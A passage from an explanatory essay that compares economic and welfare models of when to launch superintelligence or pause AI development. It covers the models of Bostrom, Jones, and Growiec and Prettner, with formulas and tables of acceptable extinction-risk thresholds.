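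The table turns these forecasts into a cost of delay. It assumes growth of 2 percent a year without the AI in question, and that a year's delay makes the faster growth start a year late. Income is then lower in every later year for as long as the fast growth lasts. (Some of the forecasts are for the United States and others for the world, so the comparison is rough.)

| Forecast | Growth with AI | Later income lost per year of delay |
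|---|---|---|
| Lowest estimate in O'Neill and colleagues | 0.12 points extra a year | 0.1% |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow case | Output 4% higher by 2040 | 0.3% |
| Widespread adoption, in O'Neill and colleagues | 0.68 points extra a year | 0.7% |
| Economists, rapid AI progress | 3.5% a year | 1.4% |
| Jones and Tonetti, fastest case | 13% a year by 2040 | 10% |
| Human-level general AI, in O'Neill and colleagues | 18% a year | 14% |
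| Intelligence explosion, in O'Neill and colleagues | 30% a year | 22% |

At 30 percent a year, incomes multiply by 190 in twenty years. After a year's delay, people would reach that level in the twenty-first year, so the last row is less alarming than it looks. How much the delay matters depends on how fast extra income loses its value as people get richer, which also largely determines how much risk is acceptable in growth models.

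### Other dangers

Delay also leaves the world exposed for longer to dangers that superintelligence might reduce. Bostrom thinks superintelligence could help governments avoid war, counter new biological weapons and foresee the consequences of large decisions. People alive today also have reason to fear disasters short of extinction, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic from which humanity would eventually recover.

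He puts no number on any of this. Suppose these dangers had a 0.2 percent chance each year of killing everyone, and superintelligence would halve it. A year's delay would then lead to about 8 million expected deaths from these dangers, compared with up to 56 million from disease and ageing. So for existing people, delay probably does less harm through these dangers than through disease and ageing, unless the world without superintelligence is much more dangerous than this example assumes.

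AI short of superintelligence can add to the same dangers, for example by making biological weapons easier to produce. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may speed up the risks while slowing the benefits. Large gains must wait until machines can do nearly every task, but an attacker needs to break only one link, perhaps by using an AI that is superhuman at software to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. If this is right, a pause would delay some near-term harms along with gains that are mostly distant.

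### What a pause on training leaves running

A year's pause in frontier training costs far less than giving up advanced AI, partly because the benefits still come later and people keep adopting existing models in the meantime. Some economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Most of the economic effect of today's models is probably still to come. The lowest growth forecasts count only recent models, so they roughly describe the growth that would continue during a pause. A pause delays the additional growth in the high forecasts.

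Users can also get more out of a model without training a new one. In a forum question posted on 1 September, *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Guthmann (2026) imagines that the best current models become free to download. Teams could then fine-tune them (train them a little further for their own purposes) with perhaps a hundredth of the original compute each year, improve the software around them, reorganise companies and run data centres more efficiently. Guthmann asks how much a pause would lower the growth of GDP and of AI capabilities over one year, five years or longer, and had not seen great analysis of this. There still seems to be no direct estimate.

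Two indirect estimates help a little. The economists expected growth of 2.5 percent overall and 3.5 percent with rapid AI progress, so if a pause held growth at the lower rate for a year, later income would be about 1 percent lower. Ivanov's perplexity figures suggest that a rule that restricted only better pretraining would leave about half of current progress untouched. The forum post *We're not ready* raises a similar concern, that a ban on large training runs would leave companies free to improve their algorithms, add chips and refine finished models. Such a partial pause would cost less than a full one but also protect less.

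Barnett doubts that the main benefits can come without the dangerous systems. One reader suggested speeding up specialised tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, while slowing down language models. Barnett replied that general agents that could replace workers in many jobs would do much more for health, because medicine depends on manufacturing and distribution as well as discovery. He thinks that what makes these agents useful also makes them risky. If he is right, today's models can't provide much of what a pause would put off, and a year's pause would delay the benefits by closer to a full year.

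### Who loses most by waiting

If superintelligence is delayed by a year, a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07 percent chance of dying during that year, and an American in their mid-eighties has roughly a 10 percent chance. If both care only about their own survival and expect the same treatments, the younger person should accept the delay if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by even slightly less than a tenth of a percentage point, while the older person should want a reduction of about ten points.

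People who are poor or ill also have more reason to want superintelligence soon, because they have less to lose in a catastrophe and more to gain from a good outcome. Bostrom concludes that anyone who gives priority to the worst off should want it sooner than someone who weighs everyone's interests equally. Life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in remaining years of life is smaller because poor countries have younger populations, but he finds that it does not close.

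This argument assumes that the poor would share in the benefits. A reader of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asks what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived to 1,400. Average remaining life expectancy worldwide would rise by about four hours. The economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expect rapid AI progress to leave the richest tenth of Americans with 80 percent of the country's wealth by 2050, and to eliminate around 10 million jobs. A worker with few savings might reasonably prefer to wait until governments have decided how to share the gains.

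Whether the old count as badly off is also debatable, since they have the fewest years left but have already had the most. Bostrom doesn't think that having lived longer weakens a person's claim to more years. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a drug that lets them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He argues that the 10-year-old doesn't have a stronger claim to it merely because they have lived less.

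The view Bostrom calls "full cup" favours a later launch. It holds that dying before about seventy is bad, but living much longer adds little. Most of the 1,400 years would then be worth little, and the old would already have nearly everything they could want from life. Giving priority to the worst off would mean protecting the young, who could still lose decades in a catastrophe. Bostrom rejects the view because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which AI might remove. He also cites a study in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people value their next year, but much weaker evidence that a 600th year would be worth as much as a 30th.

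People also care about their relatives. Grandparents might accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, and grandchildren might want speed for their grandparents' sake, but Bostrom expects the two to roughly cancel. He worries more that if the people in charge are always neither very old nor very sick, each new group may have its own reasons to wait.

### Whether only existing people count

All these estimates leave out people who might exist later. Bostrom takes this person-affecting view in his 2026 paper, but his best-known work on the subject takes an impersonal view, which counts future people too. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he estimated that humanity loses over ten trillion potential lives for every second it delays settling the local supercluster of galaxies. He still concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years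 and a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of what extinction would. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, and he held that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

If only existing people count, the same percentage point is worth about 15 months of delay at the death rate given earlier. Disputes about clinical trials or growth rates matter far less than whether only existing people count.

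Barnett argues that the 2003 reasoning doesn't apply to AI. An asteroid could leave a lifeless planet, but an AI that killed humanity would presumably survive and might settle the galaxies itself. Eight billion people would die, but the astronomical numbers would no longer count in the comparison. This argument holds only if the AI civilisation would be about as valuable as the human one it replaced. Barnett sees no reason why only biological minds should have moral value, but a civilisation of conscious machines could still be a terrible one. On the 2003 reasoning, even a 1 percent chance that the replacement would be worthless makes it worth delaying 100,000 years to cut the risk by one percentage point. Barnett's other objection seems stronger. He argues that nobody can reliably predict effects over such periods, and that a delay would have to improve the far future permanently instead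 of just postponing a transition to AI.

Bostrom's focus on existing people dismayed some readers of his earlier work. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls it very uncharacteristic, though the 2003 paper had already noted that someone who cares only about existing people should put more weight on speed. He accuses Bostrom of preparing a "motte-and-bailey", in which Bostrom would argue that society should hurry and, when challenged, retreat to the more modest claim that a calculation restricted to existing people favours hurrying. He also objects that the paper measures well-being and mostly ignores what people want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence,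 a condition Bostrom does not discuss.

The criticism of the framing has some merit. Bostrom calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that it is appropriate only if future people don't count. But his subtitle specifies "Existing People", and he writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He is also more cautious in one place in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, writing that it "becomes plausible", instead of "becomes clear", that building superintelligence reasonably soon would raise life expectancy.

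In the comments there, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, compared the usefulness of this ethical view to that of a sociopath's. He asked how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. He argued that almost any politician would call that a catastrophe, while a theory that counts only the welfare of existing people implies that little is wrong with it. Jan Kulveit, another commenter, argued that even a theory restricted to existing people could count their wishes for their children to flourish and for the world not to end.

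Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the view all things considered. He treats it as one member of a "moral parliament", in which different ethical theories each get some weight, and thinks it is worth working out what each would recommend. He added that governments spend much less on preventing climate change and managing nuclear waste than on their present citizens, so their behaviour fits a person-affecting view better than an impersonal one. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist.

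Another commenter compared two ways of launching superintelligence, one with a 32 percent chance that everyone dies and one in which 32 percent of people are certain to die and the rest live for centuries. Bostrom's basic model rates them equally because average life expectancy is the same in both. Anyone who cares at all about humanity's survival should prefer the second, but most people would find it horrifying. Bostrom replied that his simplest model shows only when life expectancy rises, and that a rise does not make the risk acceptable. He also thought that killing people by lottery might be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the expected number of deaths were the same.

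Even a little concern for future people makes the optimal delay much longer, as one reader found by rerunning the basic model from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. If launching now carries a 20 percent risk, and safety work cuts that risk by a tenth each year, people who care only about their own life expectancy should wait eight months. If they would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for future generations, they should wait 11 years, and they could still expect to live about another 1,000 years.

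## How much risk do growth models accept in exchange for advanced AI?

Bostrom's calculations measure both the risks and the benefits in years of life. A growth model also has to compare survival with income, so it needs a common unit. Charles Jones, the Stanford economist whose work on weak links came up earlier, measures both in consumption. He asks how large a risk of catastrophe, meaning human extinction, people should accept in return for much faster growth, in the working paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) and its published version, *The AI Dilemma* (2024).

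### The value of a year of life

Economists usually value an American life at about $10 million, based on how people treat small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Jones spreads the $10 million over the 40 years a 40-year-old might still live, which gives $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

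In Jones's simplest model, people choose how many years, T, to run an advanced AI. Each year of running it raises consumption at rate g and carries a hazard δ of killing everyone. To keep the algebra easy, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and the survivors then consume the same amount forever. If u(c) is the utility of consuming c, and death has a utility of zero, expected welfare is proportional to

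e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

The first factor is the chance of surviving and the second is how well the survivors live. Running the AI a little longer costs δ × u(c) in lost lives and gains g × c × u′(c) in extra consumption, where u′(c) is the value of one more unit of consumption. The gain is larger as long as

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) < g/δ.

In the model, people should turn the AI off when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches g/δ, the growth rate with AI divided by the annual risk of extinction. That value starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and an extra dollar means less to them. Population size and the discount rate don't affect the decision, since they scale the costs and the benefits equally.

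If AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year, starting it is worthwhile only if the hazard is below 10/6, or about 1.7 percent a year. That is strict compared with current proposals. The AI Futures Project's example cap of 1 percent a month is about 12 percent a year, which this rule would allow only if consumption grew by more than 72 percent a year.

How long to keep the AI running depends on gamma, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much to them if gamma is 1 (log utility), a quarter as much if it is 2, and an eighth if it is 3. With log utility, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's, and it reaches 10 only when consumption has grown 55-fold. With a gamma of 2, the value is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen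 57 percent.

| Gamma | Years of AI at a 1% hazard | Consumption afterwards | Total chance of extinction | At a 2% hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% | Never start |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% | Never start |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% | Never start |

In Jones's model, a planner with log utility should accept a one-in-three chance of ending humanity if running the AI carries a 1 percent risk of extinction each year, but should not run it at all if the annual risk is 2 percent. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

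The contrast also depends on the value of a year of life starting at 6. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones divides the same $10 million by a newer consumption figure of $56,000. Remaining life is then worth about 180 years of consumption, or 4.5 years of consumption for each of the 40 years left. With a starting value of 4.5, a 2 percent hazard is no longer too high, and under log utility the best choice becomes five years of AI at a total risk of 9.5 percent.

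The acceptable risk also depends on how much a person consumes. With a gamma of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at 2.5 years of their own consumption, and should accept a hazard of up to 4 percent a year for 10 percent growth. Someone who consumes twice the average should accept less than 0.8 percent. Jones concludes that poor people would be more willing to gamble. This fits what Bostrom says about the worst off, but below about $5,700 of consumption a year, a seventh of the American average, the formula implies that life is worse than death. Many people live on less than that and plainly want to go on living, so Jones's figures are best read as describing an average American.

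The simple model also has no growth without AI, which makes AI look better than it should. Tom Houlden's forum post about the paper *'The AI Dilemma'* adds ordinary growth of 2 percent a year. In one case close to log utility, this reduces the best length of time to run AI from 37 years to 15.

### A one-off gamble

Jones's second model is closer to the choice that most people have in mind. Society either adopts the AI permanently or never does, and adoption carries a single risk of extinction, which it faces immediately. If welfare is U₀ without AI and U_AI with it, adoption is better when (1 − δ) × U_AI is greater than U₀. The two options tie at

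δ* = 1 − U₀/U_AI.

This is a risk threshold in the sense used so far, with "never" as the second option. Jones calls it a cutoff.

The case with a gamma of 2 shows where the numbers come from. Utility is then 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. A planner adds up everyone's utility in all future years at an effective discount rate of 2 percent a year, with one point for mortality and the other for impatience after an allowance for births. Maximum utility forever would total 7/0.02 = 350. The shortfall from this maximum shrinks as consumption grows. At ordinary growth of 2 percent, it adds up to 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25, which leaves 325. With AI and 10 percent growth, it adds up to 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3, which leaves 341.7. The cutoff is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent.

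Jones runs the same calculation for an AI that makes consumption infinite overnight, and for one that also cuts the death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Gamma | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
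| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With a gamma of 2, infinite wealth would justify only a 7 percent risk because the average American already has six sevenths of the highest utility that consumption can bring. Infinite consumption adds only the last seventh, and ordinary growth would deliver about half of that anyway once the planner discounts the future. Half of a seventh is 7.1 percent. With a gamma of 3, Americans already have twelve thirteenths of the maximum utility. With a gamma of 1.01 they have only about 6 percent of it, which is why the row for 1.01 looks so different.

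If gamma is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, and a planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that a large economics literature concentrates on values above 1. That seems like a good reason to reject log utility for this bet, but it doesn't settle whether gamma is 1.5, 2 or 3. Economists estimate gamma from how people save, work and insure themselves, where the stakes are modest changes in income, and nobody has observed people choosing between today's consumption and 50 times as much.

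"Consumption" may also not cover what advanced AI might bring or take away. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) objects that a goal stated only as consumption, total utility or survival leaves much of a good life unspecified. For example, Jones's model would count it as a success if people permanently lost control of their future but machines kept them alive and rich, so the catastrophe probability used here does not include that outcome.

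### Why longer lives change the answer

When gamma is 2, halving mortality raises the highest extinction risk the model accepts from 4.9 to 29 percent, a far larger increase than infinite consumption produces. Extra consumption can only move people slightly closer to the maximum wellbeing the model allows, whereas extra years let them live longer at nearly that level. Jones describes mortality and extinction risk as in the same units, since both are chances of dying.

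In the worked example, halving mortality cuts the effective discount rate from 2 to 1.5 percent, so the maximum total rises from 350 to 467. Even if AI did not raise growth, the cutoff would be about 26 percent. If AI instead cut the death rate to the 0.07 percent that Bostrom supposes, and growth were 10 percent, the cutoff would be about 50 percent.

The discount rate then has opposite effects depending on what AI does for health. Jones lowers the part of it that doesn't come from mortality from 1 percent to −0.45 percent. (It can be negative because births add people whose welfare the planner counts.) These are the results for an AI that brings infinite consumption:

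| Gamma | Mortality unchanged, baseline | Mortality unchanged, less discounting | Mortality halved, baseline | Mortality halved, less discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 93.4% | 91.0% | 95.1% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 3.1% | 30.4% | 91.2% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.9% | 26.9% | 91.0% |

If AI brings only wealth, a more patient planner should accept less risk. Ordinary growth will make later generations rich anyway, so AI would mostly benefit the early years, while extinction would eliminate all future years of life. As the effective discount rate approaches zero, the highest extinction risk the planner should accept also approaches zero.

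In the halved-mortality case, the effective discount rate is 0.55 percent without AI and 0.05 percent with it. A constant yearly benefit is worth about 180 times its yearly value at the first rate and 2,000 times at the second, which is about eleven times as much. A future eleven times as valuable is worth accepting a one-in-eleven chance of survival, or a 91 percent risk.

That figure is sensitive to the choice of −0.45 percent, which Jones set just above the point where the total becomes infinite. At 0 percent, the cutoff would be 52 percent. The figure also depends heavily on population growth, because the model keeps the birth rate fixed when fewer people die. Jones answers this objection with a second example, in which the same number of people are born each year and each lives for a fixed time. With no discounting, doubling their lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50 percent. But the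 population doubles in that example as well.

If births instead fell just enough to keep the population on its old path, longer lives would add nothing to the total for Jones's planner, who counts years of life without regard to who lives them. The cutoff for a gamma of 2 would then return to 4.9 percent. But for someone alive today who cares only about their own future, and discounts it by 1 percent a year on top of their chance of dying, halved mortality would still justify a risk of 29 percent. The case for accepting large risks in return for medical progress therefore depends on either giving special weight to people already alive or valuing a larger population.

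### Why another model accepts a hundredth of the risk

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner ask almost the same question and find that society should accept far less risk. In their baseline, gamma is 1.5, the discount rate is 3 percent a year, and growth jumps from 1.75 to 30 percent if AI takes over the economy and serves human interests. If AI takes over but doesn't serve those interests, everyone dies at once. They find that society should go ahead only if the chance of this is below 0.28 percent. (One line of the paper has 0.0028 percent, but its table and discussion show that this is a mistake.) Even the superforecasters' median estimate, 0.38 percent, would be too high.

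These are their cutoffs at a 3 percent discount rate:

| Gamma | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any risk short of certainty | Any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 19.5% | 45.4% |
| 1.5 | 0.18% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.0009% | 0.0012% |

Gamma matters even more here than in Jones's model. But it can't explain why the two models give different results, because Growiec and Prettner's baseline gamma is lower than 2, which should raise the acceptable risk. Their higher growth rate should also raise it. The next table starts from Jones's model and changes one assumption at a time until it matches theirs.

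| Assumptions | Cutoff |
|---|---|
| Jones, gamma of 2, 10% growth, mortality unchanged | 4.9% |
| Gamma lowered to 1.5 | 10.3% |
| Growth with AI raised to 30% | 14.1% |
| Discount rate of 3%, ordinary growth of 1.75% | 15.8% |
| Growiec and Prettner's value of a year of life | 0.28% |

Almost the whole gap comes from the last step. Jones picks his utility function so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, as the evidence on small risks suggests. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at subsistence, the level of consumption below which people die, and measure consumption as a multiple of it. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence. At a gamma of 1.5, people at that level already have 99.5 percent of the utility that infinite consumption could give them. AI can add at most the remaining half a percent, and that gain justifies only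 a tiny risk.

The same assumption makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. With Jones's consumption figure of $40,000, a middle-aged American's remaining 40 years would be worth about $690 million, compared with the $10 million that economists normally use. People who valued their lives that highly would hardly ever get into a car, and nobody behaves that way. Jones's calibration therefore seems much better supported as a measure of how people value their own survival. One could still argue that humanity's survival is worth far more than the sum of its members' lives, but that would need a separate argument, which the choice of a subsistence level doesn't provide.

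Growiec and Prettner also consider later extinction. In their model, society should accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after AI takes over. This is equivalent to the 0.28 percent result, since at a discount rate of 3 percent, everything after year 196 makes up about 0.28 percent of the value of a constant future. If the danger instead keeps growing in proportion to the logarithm of consumption, society should never go ahead under their baseline assumptions. Jones leaves out this case, which is important because an AI that behaves well at first could still become dangerous.

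The paper's claim that a more patient society would accept a higher immediate risk matches its numbers for log utility but not for a gamma of 1.5. With log utility and 30 percent growth, lowering the discount rate from 3 to 0.2 percent raises the cutoff from 45 to 88 percent. With a gamma of 1.5, the same change lowers the cutoff from 0.28 to 0.08 percent, as Jones finds for an AI that brings only wealth.

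The treatment of health is the weakest part of *The Economics of p(doom)*. Growiec and Prettner grant that AI might reduce other extinction risks, such as pandemics, and call this equivalent to Jones's mortality gains. They then set it aside because these risks are tiny beside the danger from AI, and because AI might increase them. The algebra is the same, but the mortality gains can be much larger. About 1 person in 100 dies each year in Jones's model, whereas the yearly risk that a pandemic or an asteroid ends humanity is very small. If AI cut Growiec and Prettner's discount rate by half a percentage point, as halving mortality does in Jones's model, their cutoff would rise from 0.28 percent to about 17 percent.

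### Now or never, with a known risk and one planner

These cutoffs compare adopting AI now with never adopting it, so Gan separates Jones's question, how much existential risk to accept for growth, from the question of how to pace AI. Someone who puts the risk at 20 percent and accepts Jones's cutoff of 29 percent should prefer launching now to giving up AI forever. But if a five-year wait is also possible, under the assumptions of the first section's example, that person should wait, because the threshold in that example was only 9.5 percent. A risk below Jones's cutoff is therefore not an argument against a pause, and a risk above it does not show that AI should never be built, since the risk may fall.

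Jones says as much himself. He notes that it may be best to delay until safety work can't lower the risk any further, and that calculations like his apply from then on. (Houlden has extended the model to include pauses.)

Jones later considered another option, which is to spend money on safety. In his 2025 paper, people expect AI to arrive anyway and decide how much to spend on making it less dangerous. In his baseline, there is a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. People who care only about their own lives should then spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year on reducing it. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1 percent, although it is zero in a third of them, mostly because the risk is tiny or spending hardly reduces it. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4 percent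 of GDP during Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Even if rejecting AI looks right at today's level of risk, it might look wrong after a decade of safety spending on this scale.

The models also treat the risk as known. In the one-off gamble, uncertainty about the risk makes no difference, because expected welfare depends only on the average risk. The three hypothetical experts' estimates average 21 percent. If the highest acceptable risk is 29 percent, the planner adopts AI, even though the pessimist's estimate is above that cutoff. If the cutoff is 4.9 percent, the planner refuses, even though the optimist's estimate is below it.

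In the model with a yearly hazard, suppose utility is logarithmic and the planner thinks hazards of 1 and 2 percent equally likely. The best plan is then to run the AI for about seven and a half years. A planner sure of the lower hazard would run it for 40 years, and one sure of the higher hazard would never start, so averaging the two leads to a plan that suits neither. Learning which hazard is correct before or during those years would help, but the model doesn't include learning.

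Finally, both models have a single planner who decides for everyone. Growiec and Prettner point out that the real decision will probably be made by a few political leaders and company heads, whose careers suggest an unusual appetite for risk. These leaders may also feel that competition forces them to go ahead. The cutoffs describe what would be best for an average person under each set of assumptions, so they are no reason to expect developers to stop there.

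### Is a 10 percent chance of extinction the same as 10 percent of people dying?

Jones treats these two events as equally bad. He acknowledges that many people feel otherwise and that adopting their view could lower the cutoffs.

For someone who cares only about their own survival, the risk of dying individually and the risk of human extinction count equally, as they did in Bostrom's basic model. Growiec and Prettner (2025) show this formally in *The Paradox of Doom*. A selfish person discounts the future by roughly the sum of the two yearly risks, so the split between them doesn't matter.

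Jones's planner counts future people, but also treats the death of a tenth of humanity as equal to a 10 percent chance of extinction. This is an artefact of the model, which makes births proportional to the population. If a tenth of humanity died, every later generation would be a tenth smaller, so the loss would be exactly a tenth of all future welfare, the same as the expected loss from a 10 percent chance of extinction. Real populations can recover from a disaster that leaves survivors, but not from extinction.

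Growiec and Prettner distinguish individual death from extinction by modeling a family line that cares equally about all its members. Its discount rate is the extinction risk plus the individual death rate minus the birth rate. Births can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction, so when births equal deaths, only the extinction risk is left. If 1 percent of people die each year, births replace them, and there is a 0.1 percent chance each year that everyone dies, a selfish person discounts the future by about 1.1 percent a year and the family line by 0.1 percent.

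The difference between the certain death of 10 percent of people and a 10 percent chance of extinction depends on how far ahead one looks. Suppose 800 million of the world's eight billion people died and the population recovered steadily over 30 years. Over a century, humanity would lose about 1.5 percent of the years of life it would otherwise have had. A 10 percent chance of extinction means an expected loss of 10 percent, nearly seven times as much. Over a thousand years the ratio would be nearly 70. This arithmetic treats a newborn as a full replacement for someone who died, which is hard to accept. The 800 million lose their lives whether or not others are born later, and anyone who gives their deaths extra weight will see a smaller difference between the two events.

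Growiec and Prettner also draw on evolutionary theory, which predicts that natural selection favours creatures that fear a shared risk more than an equal risk that strikes individuals separately. This may explain the instinct Jones mentions, but it doesn't show that the instinct is right.

Their paper's title refers to a different effect. People who learn that extinction is more likely become more impatient, so they have less reason to invest in the future, including in preventing extinction. But a larger risk also increases the benefit of prevention, and this can easily outweigh the added impatience. The same two economists calculate in *The Economics of p(doom)* that, with log utility and 30 percent growth, society should give up 87.5 percent of its consumption every year to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction.

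A planner can build the asymmetry into the one-off gamble by giving extinction a value below zero. If extinction is worse than the loss of all the welfare in the good future by an extra amount X, the cutoff becomes

δ* = (U_AI − U₀) / (U_AI + X).

If X equals U_AI, extinction is twice as bad as Jones assumes, and every cutoff halves, from 4.9 to 2.4 percent and from 29 to 14.5 percent. Extinction would have to be about a hundred times as bad as Jones assumes to lower the cutoff with halved mortality from 29 percent to the 0.28 percent that Growiec and Prettner accept.

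## How does the threshold change when AI can be delayed instead of refused?

If the only choice were between launching superintelligence today and never having it, people who care about how long they will live should accept almost any risk. Bostrom assumes that they can expect another 40 years without it and 1,400 years with it. If p is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives them a longer life expectancy when (1 − p) × 1,400 > 40, or p is below about 97 percent. Even if superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the cutoff would be 33 percent.

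Few supporters of a pause want to rule out superintelligence forever. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building it eventually, after a very long delay. It is therefore more useful to compare launching now with launching later than with never launching.

### When any wait is worthwhile

Bostrom's timing model has four parameters. The yearly death rate is m₀ before launch (1/40, or 2.5 percent) and m₁ after a successful launch (1/1,400, or 0.07 percent). The chance that a launch today would kill everyone is p₀, and safety work reduces it at a continuous rate r, so the risk after t years is p₀e^(−rt). If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, r = −ln(1 − g), so a 10 percent yearly fall gives an r of about 0.105.

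Suppose the risk is now p, and people are deciding whether to wait slightly longer. While they wait, they die at rate m₀, and each person who dies loses a 1 − p chance of another 1/m₁ years. In return, the risk falls at rate rp, which is worth 1/m₁ years to each person it saves, and people also get to live through the waiting time itself. Waiting is better when

rp/m₁ + 1 > m₀(1 − p)/m₁,

or, after multiplying by m₁ and collecting the terms in p,

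p > (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

The right-hand side is the risk threshold between launching now and waiting at least a little. If today's risk is higher, people should wait until it has fallen to the threshold, which takes

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

years. The starting risk affects how long they wait but not the risk they finally accept. If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, someone who starts at 20 percent should wait eight months and someone who starts at 95 percent should wait about 15 years, and both should launch when the risk reaches 19 percent.

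| Risk falls each year by | Threshold for any wait | Best wait at 20% risk | Best wait at 50% risk | Threshold with the real death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 40% |
| 5% | 32% | None | 8.8 years | 12% |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 6% |
| 20% | 10% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years | 3% |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 1% |

Bostrom publishes waiting times instead of thresholds. The thresholds above, and the rows for 5 and 20 percent, are new arithmetic from his formula. (One of his published waits looks like a copying mistake. For a starting risk of 95 percent that falls by 1 percent a year, his table has 14.3 years, the same as for 80 percent, but the formula gives 31.4.)

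Faster safety progress always lowers the threshold, but it doesn't always lengthen the wait. At a starting risk of 50 percent, people should launch at once if safety work removes only 1 percent of the risk a year, because many would die during the wait while the risk barely fell. They should wait longest when safety work removes around 10 percent a year. At 50 percent a year, they can launch after four years, since little risk is left by then.

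The last column replaces Bostrom's constant death rate of 2.5 percent with the actual rate of about 0.8 percent, which affects the result more than most of his refinements do. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait rises from eight months to roughly ten years, even after accounting for today's population dying faster as it ages. Bostrom's general finding that most waits should be short therefore depends heavily on a death rate that is about three times too high for the first years of a delay.

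### Pauses of a fixed length

A government that imposes a pause may have to choose its length in advance. If launch comes after exactly D years, people can expect to live (1 − e^(−m₀D))/m₀ years before it, plus e^(−m₀D)(1 − p₀e^(−rD))/m₁ years after it. These add up to the same total as launching now, (1 − p₀)/m₁, when the risk is

p_D = (1 − e^(−m₀D)) × (1 − m₁/m₀) / (1 − e^(−(m₀ + r)D)).

The numerator is the share of people who die during the pause, reduced slightly because they were going to die eventually anyway. The denominator is the share of the original danger that an average person no longer faces at the end, either because safety work has removed it or because they have already died. These thresholds also come from Bostrom's formula and his death rates, though he doesn't calculate them himself:

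| Risk falls each year by | One-year pause | Five-year pause | Twenty-year pause | Permanent ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70% | 71% | 76% | 97% |
| 5% | 33% | 36% | 49% | 97% |
| 10% | 20% | 24% | 41% | 97% |
| 20% | 11% | 16% | 38% | 97% |
| 50% | 5% | 12% | 38% | 97% |

A longer pause is justified only by a higher risk, because each extra year removes less danger than the one before while people keep dying at the same rate. The effect is strongest when safety work is fast. If it halves the remaining risk each year, the first two years of a twenty-year pause remove three quarters of the risk, and the other eighteen would reduce it little further.

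Someone who puts the risk at 30 percent and expects it to fall by a tenth each year should prefer a one-year or five-year pause to launching now, but should prefer launching now to a twenty-year pause. At 45 percent, even the twenty-year pause is better than launching now, although about eight years would be better still. So a person can reasonably support a halt that is much too long if the only alternative is no halt. The same person could agree with a moratorium's supporters about the danger but oppose the moratorium because they expect nobody to lift it in time.

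The threshold for a permanent ban is 97 percent in every row because safety progress doesn't help people who never launch AI. For the same reason, the threshold for a pause of any length is also 97 percent if nobody makes AI safer during it.

### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

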